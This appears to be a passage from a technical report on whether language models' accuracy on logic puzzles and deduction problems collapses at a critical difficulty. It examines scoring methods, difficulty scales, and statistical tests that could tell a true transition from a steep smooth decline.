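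It can still come from the steps that lead to the label. Suppose that a deduction takes *h* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that a model guesses among the three labels whenever a step fails. Its accuracy is then

$$p^h + \frac{1 - p^h}{3}$$

With *p* = 0.9, this gives 87 per cent at two steps, 73 at five and 57 at ten. The multiplication is the same as in a 25-cell grid, but here it comes from the task itself, so scoring the labels more generously would not remove it.

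Logic grid puzzles can also have a single answer. Bruun and Smart note that the genre takes its name from a question in a 1962 puzzle, "Who owns the zebra?" The answer is one cell, but a solver usually has to place many other items to find it. If researchers asked about one randomly chosen cell in each puzzle, and the model worked in the same way, its accuracy would equal its cell score. For o3-mini on the 4 × 5 puzzles, that would be 66 per cent instead of 42. A single-answer format would therefore make the drop smaller but not remove it.

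The cut-off between labels, discussed earlier, is another way for a gradual decline to look sudden on these questions.

Scoring only the final label also hides how a model failed. A model that answers "uncertain" whenever it cannot find a proof gets every uncertain problem right without showing that no proof exists. If a third of the problems are uncertain, its accuracy on problems too hard for it will be one third, the same as random guessing among the three labels. Scoring each label separately would distinguish this strategy from guessing. Models also sometimes reach the correct label through wrong steps, so label accuracy can overstate how much sound deduction they have done.

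### Is a half-right deduction worth half the marks?

Partial credit distinguishes a model that misplaces two residents from one that fills the grid at random. It can also reveal a decline before whole-puzzle scores fall much.

But scoring by cell can also make failure look like partial success. On the puzzles that GPT-4o failed, it got roughly 40 per cent of cells right, while random arrangements would get about 22 per cent. Some of that difference requires little reasoning, because a clue such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3" fills in a cell directly. GPT-4o's overall cell score of 50.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it did half of the deduction.

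The objection is stronger for proofs. In the Kaizen problem from the start of this report, a solver could get five of the six steps right, overlook that redistribution requires social balance, and answer "uncertain" instead of "false". Marking by steps would give that proof 83 per cent, even though it does not reach its conclusion. Anyone relying on the verdict needs the whole argument to be valid, and exact match measures that directly.

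The size of the drop also depends on the kind of partial credit used. If a solver links every name, drink and hobby correctly but shifts all the residents by one house, its cell score can be zero. Bruun and Smart found that this rarely mattered. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) avoids the problem by first matching the rows as closely as possible and then counting the swaps needed to correct each column. On grids with four rows, a low count is weak evidence of partial understanding, because even a randomly ordered column needs only about 1.9 swaps on average and never more than three.

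### Current scores

Later models have solved most of *ZebraLogic*. In June 2026, the best entry on its official leaderboard was o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which solved 91.7 per cent of puzzles and filled in 95.7 per cent of cells correctly. LLM Stats' leaderboard lists higher whole-puzzle scores, led by Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking with 97.3 per cent. Even if all 27 puzzles it missed were X-Large, it would have solved 86.5 per cent of that band, compared with o1's 42.5 per cent. Any collapse in this model's accuracy must occur mostly beyond 6 × 6 grids.

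Accuracy on other puzzles also appears to drop sharply under all-or-nothing scoring. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on five instances of each puzzle at each of four difficulty levels. On Tents, Keen and several others, GPT-5 solved all five at the "normal" level and none at the "hard" level. With so few instances, true success rates of 80 and 20 per cent could produce the same figures. On Solo, a form of Sudoku, it solved five, none, five and four as the level rose, so something other than difficulty must have caused the failures at the second level.

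*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested newer models on especially hard puzzles. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro attempted 200 puzzles of each of three kinds and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 per cent of 50 extreme Sudokus, all the puzzles in a set called Snowflake, and 26 per cent of hard mazes. It reached its output limit on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed. Each model tested in October returned 16 to 18 malformed maze grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. All-or-nothing scoring counts such a grid as wrong, just as it does a route that goes through a wall.

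## Does the drop survive a change of the difficulty scale?

Partial credit changes the vertical axis of an accuracy curve, but the horizontal axis, the difficulty scale, can matter just as much. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another can turn a gradual decline into a collapse, or the reverse, without changing any of the model's answers.

### Discs and moves

The Tower of Hanoi solver described earlier shows the effect. It gets 99 per cent of its moves right and fails a puzzle if it makes one wrong move, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

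| Discs | Moves | Success | Drop from one disc fewer | Drop per extra move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | | |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 13 points | 0.80 points |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 20 points | 0.63 points |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 25 points | 0.39 points |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 20 points | 0.16 points |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 7 points | 0.03 points |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 0.6 points | 0.001 points |

The model's success rate drops sharply between five and eight discs when plotted against the number of discs, but it declines exponentially when plotted against the number of moves, falling fastest at the start and more slowly from then on. The sharp drop therefore comes from the choice of scale rather than from any change in the model at seven discs.

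The choice of axis also affects how large an improvement looks. If the model's error rate halves, it solves eight-disc puzzles as often as it used to solve seven-disc ones, and the whole curve shifts right by one disc. A tenfold reduction in errors shifts the curve by only 3.3 discs, but when difficulty is measured in moves, the same reduction stretches the curve to ten times its length.

Measuring difficulty by the number of moves does not always remove the plateau, as Raju and Netrapalli found with the Tower of Hanoi. The number of moves also does not measure difficulty across different puzzles, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at river crossing when the solution took only 11 moves.

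Tests of deduction can produce the same illusion. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* used chains of rules that doubled in length from 1 to 128 steps, and stopped testing most models once their accuracy fell below 95 per cent. One small model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored at least 95 per cent at 64 steps and 70 per cent at 128. The last doubling alone added 64 steps, which can make a steady decline look abrupt. If the error rate per step were constant, 70 per cent accuracy at 128 steps would imply 84 per cent at 64. With 20 prompts per length, a model with a true accuracy of 84 per cent would still score 95 per cent or better about one time in seven.

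Some difficulty scales, such as the puzzle levels used by Utsho and colleagues, only rank problems. These levels have no unit, so the slope of accuracy between two levels has no fixed meaning. The researchers' description of the failures also suggests a decline over several levels, with partial failures at levels 3 and 4 and often invalid or incomplete outputs from level 5 onward.

However, redrawing a curve on a different difficulty scale proves little by itself, because any steadily falling curve becomes a straight line if difficulty is defined as the share of attempts that fail. A scale is useful for judging steepness only if there is a reason to use it other than the results. The number of moves meets this condition because it counts the operations a solver must carry out.

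### What the square root does to LoCM

LoCM is the square root of a raw score, *S*, which adds up weighted logical operators and inference steps. If each unit of *S* carries the same small risk of error, the share of problems that a model solves falls exponentially with *S*. On the LoCM axis, the same decline has a different shape:

$$e^{-kS} = e^{-k\,\text{LoCM}^2}$$

With *k* = 0.04, the model solves 96 per cent of problems at a LoCM of 1, 85 per cent at 2, 70 per cent at 3, 53 per cent at 4, 37 per cent at 5 and 24 per cent at 6. Accuracy falls by 4 points over the first unit of LoCM and by 17 over the fourth, then the curve flattens again. Taking the square root therefore produces a slow decline followed by a steeper one, a pattern absent from the raw score, though the drop is much more gradual than in the disc example.

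Zhang and colleagues chose both the weights and the square root for their correlation with accuracy. For the weights, they tried many combinations on a separate set of problems and kept the one with the strongest correlation. The correlation was only slightly weaker with the plain total or a logarithm (−0.384) than with the square root, yet these three scales give the curve different shapes. On the logarithmic scale, an exponential decline in *S* would look much like the Tower of Hanoi curve plotted against the number of discs.

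This choice probably did not bias the results towards a sharp drop. The correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, so choosing a scale with a high correlation tends to favour scales on which accuracy falls evenly. Zhang and colleagues also had a practical reason for using the square root. A few problems have very high raw scores, so bins based on *S* would have crowded most of the others into a narrow range.

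That reason makes sense only if the nine bins have equal widths, because bins with equal numbers of problems would contain the same problems on either scale. The paper does not specify the widths, but the scores in the easiest bin also suggest that they are equal. Eleven of the sixteen scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that this bin has 60 problems. Dividing the 1,500 test problems equally would have put about 167 in each bin.

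### The nine bins, corrected for guessing

The table covers three models from the paper, all now old. It uses the earlier correction for guessing, which turns an accuracy of *a* into (*a* − 1/3)/(2/3). The figures are percentages, and each drop is the fall in the share solved from the previous bin, calculated before rounding.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
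| **Qwen2.5-7B**, accuracy | 95.0 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 60.0 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Solved | 93 | 78 | 62 | 40 | 31 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Drop | | 15 | 15 | 22 | 9 | 25 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Qwen3-14B**, accuracy | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 45.5 | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Solved | 100 | 92 | 73 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 18 | −2 | 1 |
| Drop | | 8 | 18 | −3 | 8 | 13 | 37 | 20 | −3 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1**, accuracy | 95.3 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
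| Solved | 93 | 79 | 81 | 67 | 58 | 39 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Drop | | 14 | −2 | 14 | 9 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B has no initial plateau. Its accuracy falls by 15 points immediately, and its largest drop, 25 points, follows a drop of only 9. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy declines over seven bins, by no more than 18 points in any of them. Qwen3-14B provides the strongest evidence for a sharp drop. It solves 55 per cent of the problems in the sixth bin, 18 per cent in the seventh and essentially none in the eighth.

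Sampling error makes the smaller differences unreliable. With 167 problems in a bin and accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 6 points for the share solved and about 8 points for the drop between two such bins. Qwen2.5-7B's drops of 9 and 25 points could both come from a steady decline of about 17 points per bin. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen3-14B's 37-point drop.

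### How much the square root explains

The next table shows the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the share expected if accuracy declines exponentially in *S*. The value of *k* is fitted separately for each row. The calculation assumes nine equal bins between LoCM 1.4 and 9.7, the lowest and highest values in the paper's breakdown by number of premises. A somewhat wider range gives similar results.

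| Solved (exponential in *S*), % | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 93 (94) | 87 (88) | 81 (79) | 74 (69) | 55 (59) | 56 (49) | 39 (39) | 30 (30) | 15 (23) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93 (93) | 79 (85) | 81 (75) | 67 (63) | 58 (52) | 39 (41) | 22 (31) | 21 (23) | 20 (16) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 (87) | 78 (73) | 62 (57) | 40 (41) | 31 (28) | 6 (18) | 8 (10) | 5 (6) | 0 (3) |
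| Gemma 3 27B | 90 (92) | 88 (84) | 85 (73) | 75 (61) | 55 (49) | 24 (38) | 26 (28) | 13 (20) | 11 (14) |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 (93) | 92 (84) | 73 (74) | 76 (63) | 69 (51) | 55 (40) | 18 (30) | −2 (22) | 1 (16) |
| Average of all sixteen models | 87 (88) | 72 (76) | 58 (61) | 47 (46) | 35 (33) | 22 (22) | 14 (14) | 8 (8) | 8 (5) |

For GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1, the exponential is off by at most 9 points, which is not much more than the sampling error. No critical point is needed to explain their curves on the LoCM axis. The exponential also fits Qwen2.5-7B fairly well, except in the sixth bin.

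The exponential does not fit Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-14B. Gemma's accuracy is 12 to 14 points above the curve in the third and fourth bins and 14 points below it in the sixth. Qwen3-14B's accuracy is 18 points above the curve in the fifth bin and 24 points below it in the eighth. Accuracy in both models stays high for longer than the exponential predicts and then falls faster, so the square root cannot fully explain their drops.

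Plotting accuracy against the raw score *S* instead of LoCM also moves the steepest part of some curves. Equal steps in LoCM cover increasingly large ranges of *S*, from about 4 units between the centres of the first two bins to 16 between the last two. Qwen2.5-7B's largest drop on the LoCM axis is between the fifth and sixth bins, where its accuracy falls by 2.3 points per unit of *S*. Its accuracy falls fastest per unit of *S* between the first and second bins, by about 3.5 points. Utsho and colleagues place the threshold at the steepest point, which for this model would be among moderately hard problems on the LoCM axis but among the easiest on the *S* axis.

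Qwen3-14B's collapse still appears after this change, though it looks less exceptional. The share of problems it solves falls by about 3 points per unit of *S* between the second and third bins, and by about the same between the sixth and seventh. In the long stretch between these two drops, it falls by only 0.65 points per unit.

### Problems with a similar number of premises

Zhang and colleagues compared problems with similar numbers of premises to show that LoCM measures more than length. Their figures also show the shape of the decline. In the group with 14 to 17 premises, accuracy was 77.8, 66.7, 61.7 and 49.6 per cent in four successive LoCM intervals. In the group with one to five, it was 96.8, 95.3, 93.1 and 85.4 per cent.

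After correction for guessing, the share of the longer problems solved falls from 67 per cent to 50, 42 and then 24 per cent. The drops of 17, 8 and 18 points show no sign of accuracy levelling off or falling suddenly, although these problems span LoCM 5.1 to 9.7, the range in which Qwen3-14B's accuracy collapses. An exponential decline in *S* would give about 62, 51, 40 and 30 per cent.

On the shorter problems, accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster, with drops of 2, 3 and 12 percentage points. But the exponential also falls slowly at first on the LoCM axis, and the model still solves 78 per cent of these problems at the last data point. With only four data points in each group, these comparisons could miss a sharp drop over a narrow range. They do show that the broad decline can look fairly even when the number of premises stays about the same.

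### Lifted curves and shifted curves

Zhang and colleagues argue that training and chain-of-thought prompting give the curve a "vertical lift" without a "horizontal extension". The two are hard to tell apart when accuracy falls with difficulty, because a curve that is higher everywhere also drops to any given accuracy at a higher difficulty.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy falls from 85.1 to 37.4 per cent between the second and sixth bins, or about 12 points per bin. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the model's accuracy on the whole test by about 8 points. At 12 points per bin, an 8-point gain is equivalent to shifting the curve right by two-thirds of a bin. Training raised accuracy with direct answers by only 1.4 points, equivalent to about a ninth of a bin. Neither change would reliably move the visible start of the drop from one bin to the next.

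A shift would leave accuracy on the hardest problems at the level of guessing, because the curve is flat there, whereas a uniform lift would raise it. Zhang and colleagues report that every trained version of the model still converged to guessing. On the easiest problems, the untrained model already scores about 95 per cent, so training can add little. The curves therefore nearly meet at both ends and separate in the middle, which looks more like a shift than a uniform lift.

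With chain-of-thought, as described earlier, training helped most in the band with the highest LoCM. It also helped most there with tree-of-thought (6.1 points) and DetermLR (5.4), two methods that explore or refine several lines of reasoning. The untrained model solved few problems in that band, so even a gain of 5 to 7 points is a large relative improvement. If training had helped only before the fixed limit that Zhang and colleagues infer, that limit could still have produced curves that meet at the bottom.

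In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues say that HexLogicAgent, which lays out six related claims before deducing, does postpone the transition. Their evidence is again higher accuracy at the same LoCM, with a gap that widens as problems get harder. The gain was larger this time. HexLogicAgent beat the next-best method by under 3 points on average, but the curves compare it with direct answers and chain-of-thought. It beat chain-of-thought by 10 to 14 points on average across five sets of problems. With accuracy falling 12 points per bin, that lead equals a shift of about one bin, which is large enough to see.

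The two papers use different models and problems, so this comparison is rough. Still, the lift the group describes in one paper and the delay it describes in the other could be the same effect at different sizes. HexLogicAgent also used far more computation, averaging 94 seconds per problem compared with 2.5 for chain-of-thought. On two smaller models, it no longer consistently beat the training-based methods.

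### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can fall smoothly even when a model has a sharp threshold on individual problems. Suppose a model solves every problem that takes up to five steps and none that takes more. A five-step problem with 26 points' worth of operators has a raw score of 36, and so does a seven-step problem with 22 points' worth. Both have a LoCM of 6, but the model solves only the first. If the share of problems with more than five steps rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent over five successive LoCM bins, the share solved falls in a straight line from 90 to 10 per cent.

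This kind of mixing is likely in the real data. If the correlation of about −0.4 comes from individual answers, LoCM accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in whether they are right. That leaves room for problems with the same LoCM to differ a great deal in difficulty, although even an ideal difficulty score would account for less than 100 per cent when answers are marked only right or wrong.

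Zhang and colleagues also found signs that a model handled similar problems in different ways. When the correct answer was "true" or "false", the model's written reasoning got longer as LoCM rose. When it was "uncertain", the responses fell into two groups. Some gave the answer almost immediately, even at moderate or high LoCM, while others contained long derivations with mixed results. A curve that pools the three answers combines these patterns.

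*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* contains a more extreme contrast. Its seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, made no mistakes on plain chains of 128 steps but almost always failed on five-step chains with an extra premise that contradicted the result of the second step. Only "indeterminate" counted as correct on these five-step chains. The prompt did not tell the models to use that label for contradictory premises, so the errors may come from a different interpretation of the label.

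The shape of the accuracy curve depends less on why the models fail than on the contrast in their accuracy between the two kinds of problem. In a test that mixed the two, the models' accuracy would equal the share of plain chains, so it would fall gradually or suddenly depending on how quickly the test designer added contradictions. Most of these models also did well with up to 32 irrelevant rules and declined only at higher numbers, if at all. The kind of problem therefore affected their accuracy much more than its length did.

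Averaging over models has a similar smoothing effect. The average of the sixteen models stays within 4 points of the exponential in every bin, although Qwen3-14B misses its own exponential by as much as 24 points. Averaging models that drop sharply at different LoCM values produces a smooth decline, so the average is no evidence against a sharp drop in Qwen3-14B. It counts against the earlier suggestion that one difficult kind of proof becomes common at a certain LoCM, because all sixteen models, and therefore their average, should then drop there.

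Zhang and colleagues hold that reasoning collapses at critical values of LoCM. Even sharp thresholds on individual problems would not fully support this claim, because problems with the same LoCM could fall on opposite sides of a model's threshold. In that case, the threshold may be real, but LoCM does not control it.

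## Which tests could tell a transition from a steep smooth decline?

A single accuracy curve can be steep without being a phase transition, however researchers score the answers or scale the difficulty. To distinguish a transition from a steep smooth decline, researchers need other measurements, such as the same curve at several sizes or many attempts at the same problem. The table lists five tests.

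| Test | What a transition predicts | What a smooth decline predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare curves at several system sizes | The drop keeps getting steeper as size grows | The steepness levels off, or the drop only moves |
| Look at the spread of outcomes near the drop | Two clusters with little in between | One cluster that shifts gradually |
| Attempt each problem many times | Problems flip from nearly always solved to nearly never solved | Success rates pass through the middle values |
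| Fit a smooth law to easy problems | The law fails from the critical point onwards | The law also predicts the hard problems |
| Examine how the model works | The process changes where accuracy drops | The same process makes more errors |

### Steepness and size

The first test needs a measure of size that can grow while difficulty stays fixed, such as the number of variables in random 3-SAT. For deduction, size could be the number of premises, with the share of irrelevant premises as the control variable. Size could also be the model's number of parameters or the amount of working it may write.

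If size refers to the problems, any sharpening may come from the problems rather than the model. In the random English sentences of *Natural Language Satisfiability*, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable gets sharper as the problems grow, even without a language model. A model's drop in accuracy could get sharper just because it follows that change.

A drop can also get narrower just because it moves to a lower value of the control variable. Suppose a model must get every step right, and the control variable is its error rate per step. With 10 steps, success falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the error rate rises from about 1 to 21 per cent. With 100 steps, the same fall happens between about 0.1 and 2.3 per cent. The second range is about a ninth as wide, but in both cases the error rate has to rise about 20-fold. Researchers therefore need to compare the width of the drop with its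 position.

Nobody appears to have run the full test on a language model solving deduction problems. The results in Zhang and colleagues' *Logical Phase Transitions* allow a crude version, with the number of parameters as the size. From the smallest model to the largest, the biggest drop in accuracy between neighbouring bins was 18.4, 16.9, 15.7 and 15.2 points in the Qwen2.5 family, and 8.9, 19.0, 19.8 and 20.2 points in the Gemma 3 family.

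Neither family shows the drop steepening with model size. The Gemma drops seem to get steeper when measured in points, but the smallest model scored only 55 per cent in the easiest bin, 22 points above chance level, so it had little room to fall. As a share of each model's distance from chance in that bin, the four drops are 41, 33, 31 and 34 per cent. The check is weak because the sampling error on each drop is about 5 points and nine bins cannot reveal a very narrow drop.

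In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues varied both the ratio of clauses to variables and the number of variables, but in separate experiments. The right design would have varied the ratio at each of several numbers of variables, producing a set of curves to compare.

Researchers have run tests of this kind on neural networks with other control variables. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) uses noise as the control variable and the number of parameters as the size. It measures the noise levels at which each model's accuracy falls to several chosen values, then plots these noise levels against model size to show how the width of the drop changes.

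*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) varies how heavily a network is pruned and treats the amount of training data, $N$, as the system size. The curves for different amounts of data coincide after rescaling, but the exponent $\nu$ is about 8 or more. The width of the drop shrinks as $N^{-1/\nu}$, so ten times as much data would narrow it by only about a quarter. The paper interprets this as a special kind of transition that sharpens extremely slowly. Distinguishing such slow sharpening from a crossover would take a huge range of sizes.

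### Two clusters of outcomes

If accuracy has a transition like the melting of ice, outcomes near the critical point should fall into two clusters, just as ice and liquid water can coexist at 0°C with nothing halfway between them. A single cluster would still be compatible with a continuous transition, which need not produce two.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues looked for clusters among training runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

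The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more smoothly. Suppose 30, 45, 55 and 70 per cent of copies succeed at four successive sizes. The most common result switches from failure to success between the second and third sizes, although the share of successes rises by only 10 percentage points. A researcher who trained one model of each size could, by chance, see a jump at any of these sizes.

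The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error score (the largest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the problems), so they were not a product of exact-match scoring. The split into clusters appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the minimum capacity for learning the task. Above that minimum, the chance of learning it rose gradually.

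They found similar clusters on the MMLU exam questions. They randomised the final layers of a small Qwen2.5 model and retrained it from 80 different starting points on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near zero and the other scored 25 per cent or above. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the clusters mainly reflect whether a model had learned to answer in the required format.

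These experiments varied model size and training, but not problem difficulty. Each addition model was tested on problems of one length, so the clusters don't show how a trained model fails as problems get harder. Researchers could find out by plotting the distribution of one model's partial-credit scores at each level of difficulty.

The few results of this kind differ. In the logic grids that Bruun and Smart tested, o3-mini's answers were mostly either entirely right or badly wrong. But *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports that a small Sudoku-solving network, which is not a language model, typically got 78 to 80 of the 81 cells right in puzzles it failed. How answers cluster may also depend on how a puzzle links its cells.

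### Many attempts at the same problem

A model can average 50 per cent on two sets of 100 problems in different ways. In set A, it solves every problem half the time. In set B, it always solves 50 of the problems and never solves the others. One attempt at each problem gives a score of about 50 per cent on both sets.

Eight attempts at each problem are enough to tell the two sets apart. In set A, about 71 per cent of the problems will have three, four or five successes, and fewer than 1 per cent will have none or eight. In set B, every problem will have either none or eight.

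A transition would produce a pattern like set B near the drop, but so would a mixture of easy and hard problems. A stronger test would make each problem harder in steps, for example by lengthening its proof, and measure the success rate at each step. If the drop were a transition, the success rate should fall sharply on each problem, and at about the same difficulty across problems.

A peak in variance at 50 per cent is no substitute for this test. Physical systems often fluctuate most near a critical point, so such a peak might look like evidence. But when answers are simply right or wrong, the variance of a mark is $a(1-a)$, where *a* is the average accuracy. This is always highest at *a* = 0.5. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem *i*, the variance has two parts:

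$$a(1-a) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

The two parts are 0.25 and 0 in set A, and 0 and 0.25 in set B. The total is 0.25 in both, and any curve that passes through 50 per cent, smooth or not, will have this peak. Telling the sets apart requires measuring each part separately, which takes repeated attempts. *Logical Phase Transitions* used single answers, so the parts cannot be measured from its data.

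In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem, with 50 problems of each type and length. On three-digit addition in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and 98 per cent within 32. If the model had an 8 per cent chance on every problem, it would be expected to solve 93 per cent within 32 attempts, so these problems resemble set A.

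On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a 14-billion-parameter version rose from 14 to 84 per cent. It would have reached 99 per cent if it had been equally likely to solve every problem, so some problems were much harder for it than others.

The most abrupt change was in a version with 7 billion parameters. On multiplication in base 7, the share of problems it never solved in 32 attempts rose from 6 per cent with three-digit numbers to 74 per cent with four-digit numbers. A smooth law comes close to reproducing this rise. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If the model gets each product right 76 per cent of the time and makes no other mistakes, its chance of success per attempt is 8.5 per cent with three digits and 1.2 per cent with four. After 32 attempts, 6 per cent of the three-digit problems and 67 per cent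 of the four-digit problems would remain unsolved.

A model that fails a problem in all 32 attempts may still be able to solve it, and small test sets have the same limitation. Partly for this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues sampled at least 16,384 answers per problem in their study of open-ended mathematics.

*Speed is Confidence* reports a retest of the Sudoku network on the 2,037 puzzles it had failed, with the digits relabelled in up to eight ways. Relabelling, such as swapping every 3 with every 7, doesn't change a puzzle's logic. The network solved 89.3 per cent of these puzzles under at least one labelling, so most of the failures depended on how the digits were labelled and not on logical difficulty alone. The 217 puzzles it never solved had far fewer cells with only one possible digit, and may be beyond its ability.

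*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines 148 states in language models' reasoning from which the first four attempts had given unclear results. Four new attempts from each state produced both successes and failures in 58 per cent of cases. That figure would be about 88 per cent if every state had a success rate of exactly 50 per cent, and zero if each state's outcome were already settled. Many of these states therefore have intermediate chances of success, as one would expect if the decline were smooth. But the researchers selected the states for their unclear results, so the figure doesn't measure how common such states are.

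Other tasks vary widely in difficulty. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters solved 55 per cent of a set of command-line tasks on the first attempt and 84 per cent within 32 attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved nearly all of them by then.

Researchers can estimate this spread without thousands of attempts per problem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1, to describe how success rates vary between questions. The curve can have a single hump around 50 per cent, as in set A, or two peaks near 0 and 100 per cent, as in set B. Fitting this curve at each difficulty level would show whether the success rates on deduction problems split into two groups as accuracy drops.

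### Predicting hard problems from easy ones

The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues reported also allow a rough version of the fourth test. The next table makes the same assumptions as before about the bins and the exponential decline in the raw score *S*, but fits the exponential only to the five easiest bins. It shows the predicted share of problems solved in the four hardest bins, with the observed share in brackets, after correction for guessing.

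| Predicted (observed), % | Bin 6 | Bin 7 | Bin 8 | Bin 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 (56) | 39 (39) | 31 (30) | 23 (15) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 46 (39) | 36 (22) | 28 (21) | 21 (20) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51 (24) | 42 (26) | 33 (13) | 26 (11) |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 (55) | 47 (18) | 39 (−2) | 31 (1) |

The prediction works well for GPT-4.1 Mini and fairly well for DeepSeek V3.1. It fails for Gemma 3 27B from the sixth bin onwards. For Qwen3-14B it is almost exactly right in the sixth bin, then misses by 29, 41 and 30 points, as we would expect if the model had passed a critical point.

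However, these failures rule out only one smooth law. The attention-noise formula described earlier is also smooth, but its plateau makes the drop hard to predict from accuracy on easy problems. In the version with *q* = 2, two models that score nearly 100 and 98 per cent at length 25 would score 63 and 22 per cent at length 100. Testing each model on 50 problems of length 25 would hardly distinguish them. The test is therefore more informative when a prediction succeeds, as with GPT-4.1 Mini, than when it fails.

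*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that the training computation *T* needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on logic problems rises smoothly with the depth of reasoning *D*, following a power law, $T \propto D^{\gamma}$. The exponent *γ* was 1.05 when the problems contained only if-then rules, and 2.60 in the richest logic, which also had quantifiers. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training computation in the simplest case and six times as much in the richest. With a threshold of 85 per cent accuracy, the fits were about as good and the exponents changed only slightly.

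The power law held over the range tested, which counts against the claim that the threshold is intrinsic to the models. If training could not get past some depth, the required training would grow without limit near that depth and the power law would break down. But the power law doesn't show whether accuracy falls sharply or gradually with depth after training. A model's accuracy could still collapse just beyond the depth it had learned to handle, even if that depth increased smoothly with training.

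### Changes in how the model works

Apple's researchers found that models wrote out less reasoning on large puzzles, which is the best available sign that the process changes near a drop in accuracy. In the graph searches, however, DeepSeek-R1 usually missed one link and then carried on correctly, which looks like the same process with an occasional error.

Utsho and colleagues describe a shift from partial failures to invalid or incomplete outputs. This is weaker evidence of a transition, because a gradual increase in errors could also make a partly sound solution unusable. They caution that the shift doesn't mean the models "stop reasoning". Zhang and colleagues' HexLogicAgent paper sorts wrong answers into insufficient reasoning, overconfidence and logical fallacies. Plotting the share of each type against LoCM would show whether the mix changes where accuracy drops.

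A more direct approach is to interfere with a model's reasoning. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced an error into one step of a chain of reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, school mathematics and PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with invented words such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus".

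The effect of a wrong step typically peaked 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, and steps after this "reasoning horizon" had little or even harmful influence on the answer. On the logic problems, though, the effect peaked at the last of the 16 steps for two of the three models, so no steps came after it. The third model, Gemma 2 9B, solved 99 per cent of the problems, but a wrong step made it favour the correct answer more strongly, so its answers evidently didn't depend on the written steps in the usual way.

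The study shows that a model's reliance on its written reasoning can change while accuracy stays high. It cannot show whether that reliance changes where accuracy drops, because Ye and colleagues used only problems the model answered correctly and varied a step's position, not the problem's difficulty. Deleting the later steps also complicates the results, since a wrong step may have little effect if the earlier steps already determine the answer. To test the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to repeat the method on proofs of increasing length, including ones the model gets wrong.

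*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for a change in process during training. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to produce Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The simultaneous jumps mentioned earlier came around epochs 230 to 250 of 600. For example, the average length of correct words began to rise then from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The training loss showed no comparable break.

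We can learn little about difficulty from these results, because they track changes during training, whereas a model facing harder problems has already finished training. The experiments also used only one network size, so they could not test whether the change is sharper in larger networks.

Their main measure of reorganisation also partly depends on how many words are correct. They counted the correct and incorrect words in each block of 21 and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. If each word were correct with probability *f*, independently of the others, the ratio would be 1 − *f* for correct words and *f* for incorrect ones. The ratios would therefore change in the same way if a model gradually learned to write more correct words and its errors remained random.
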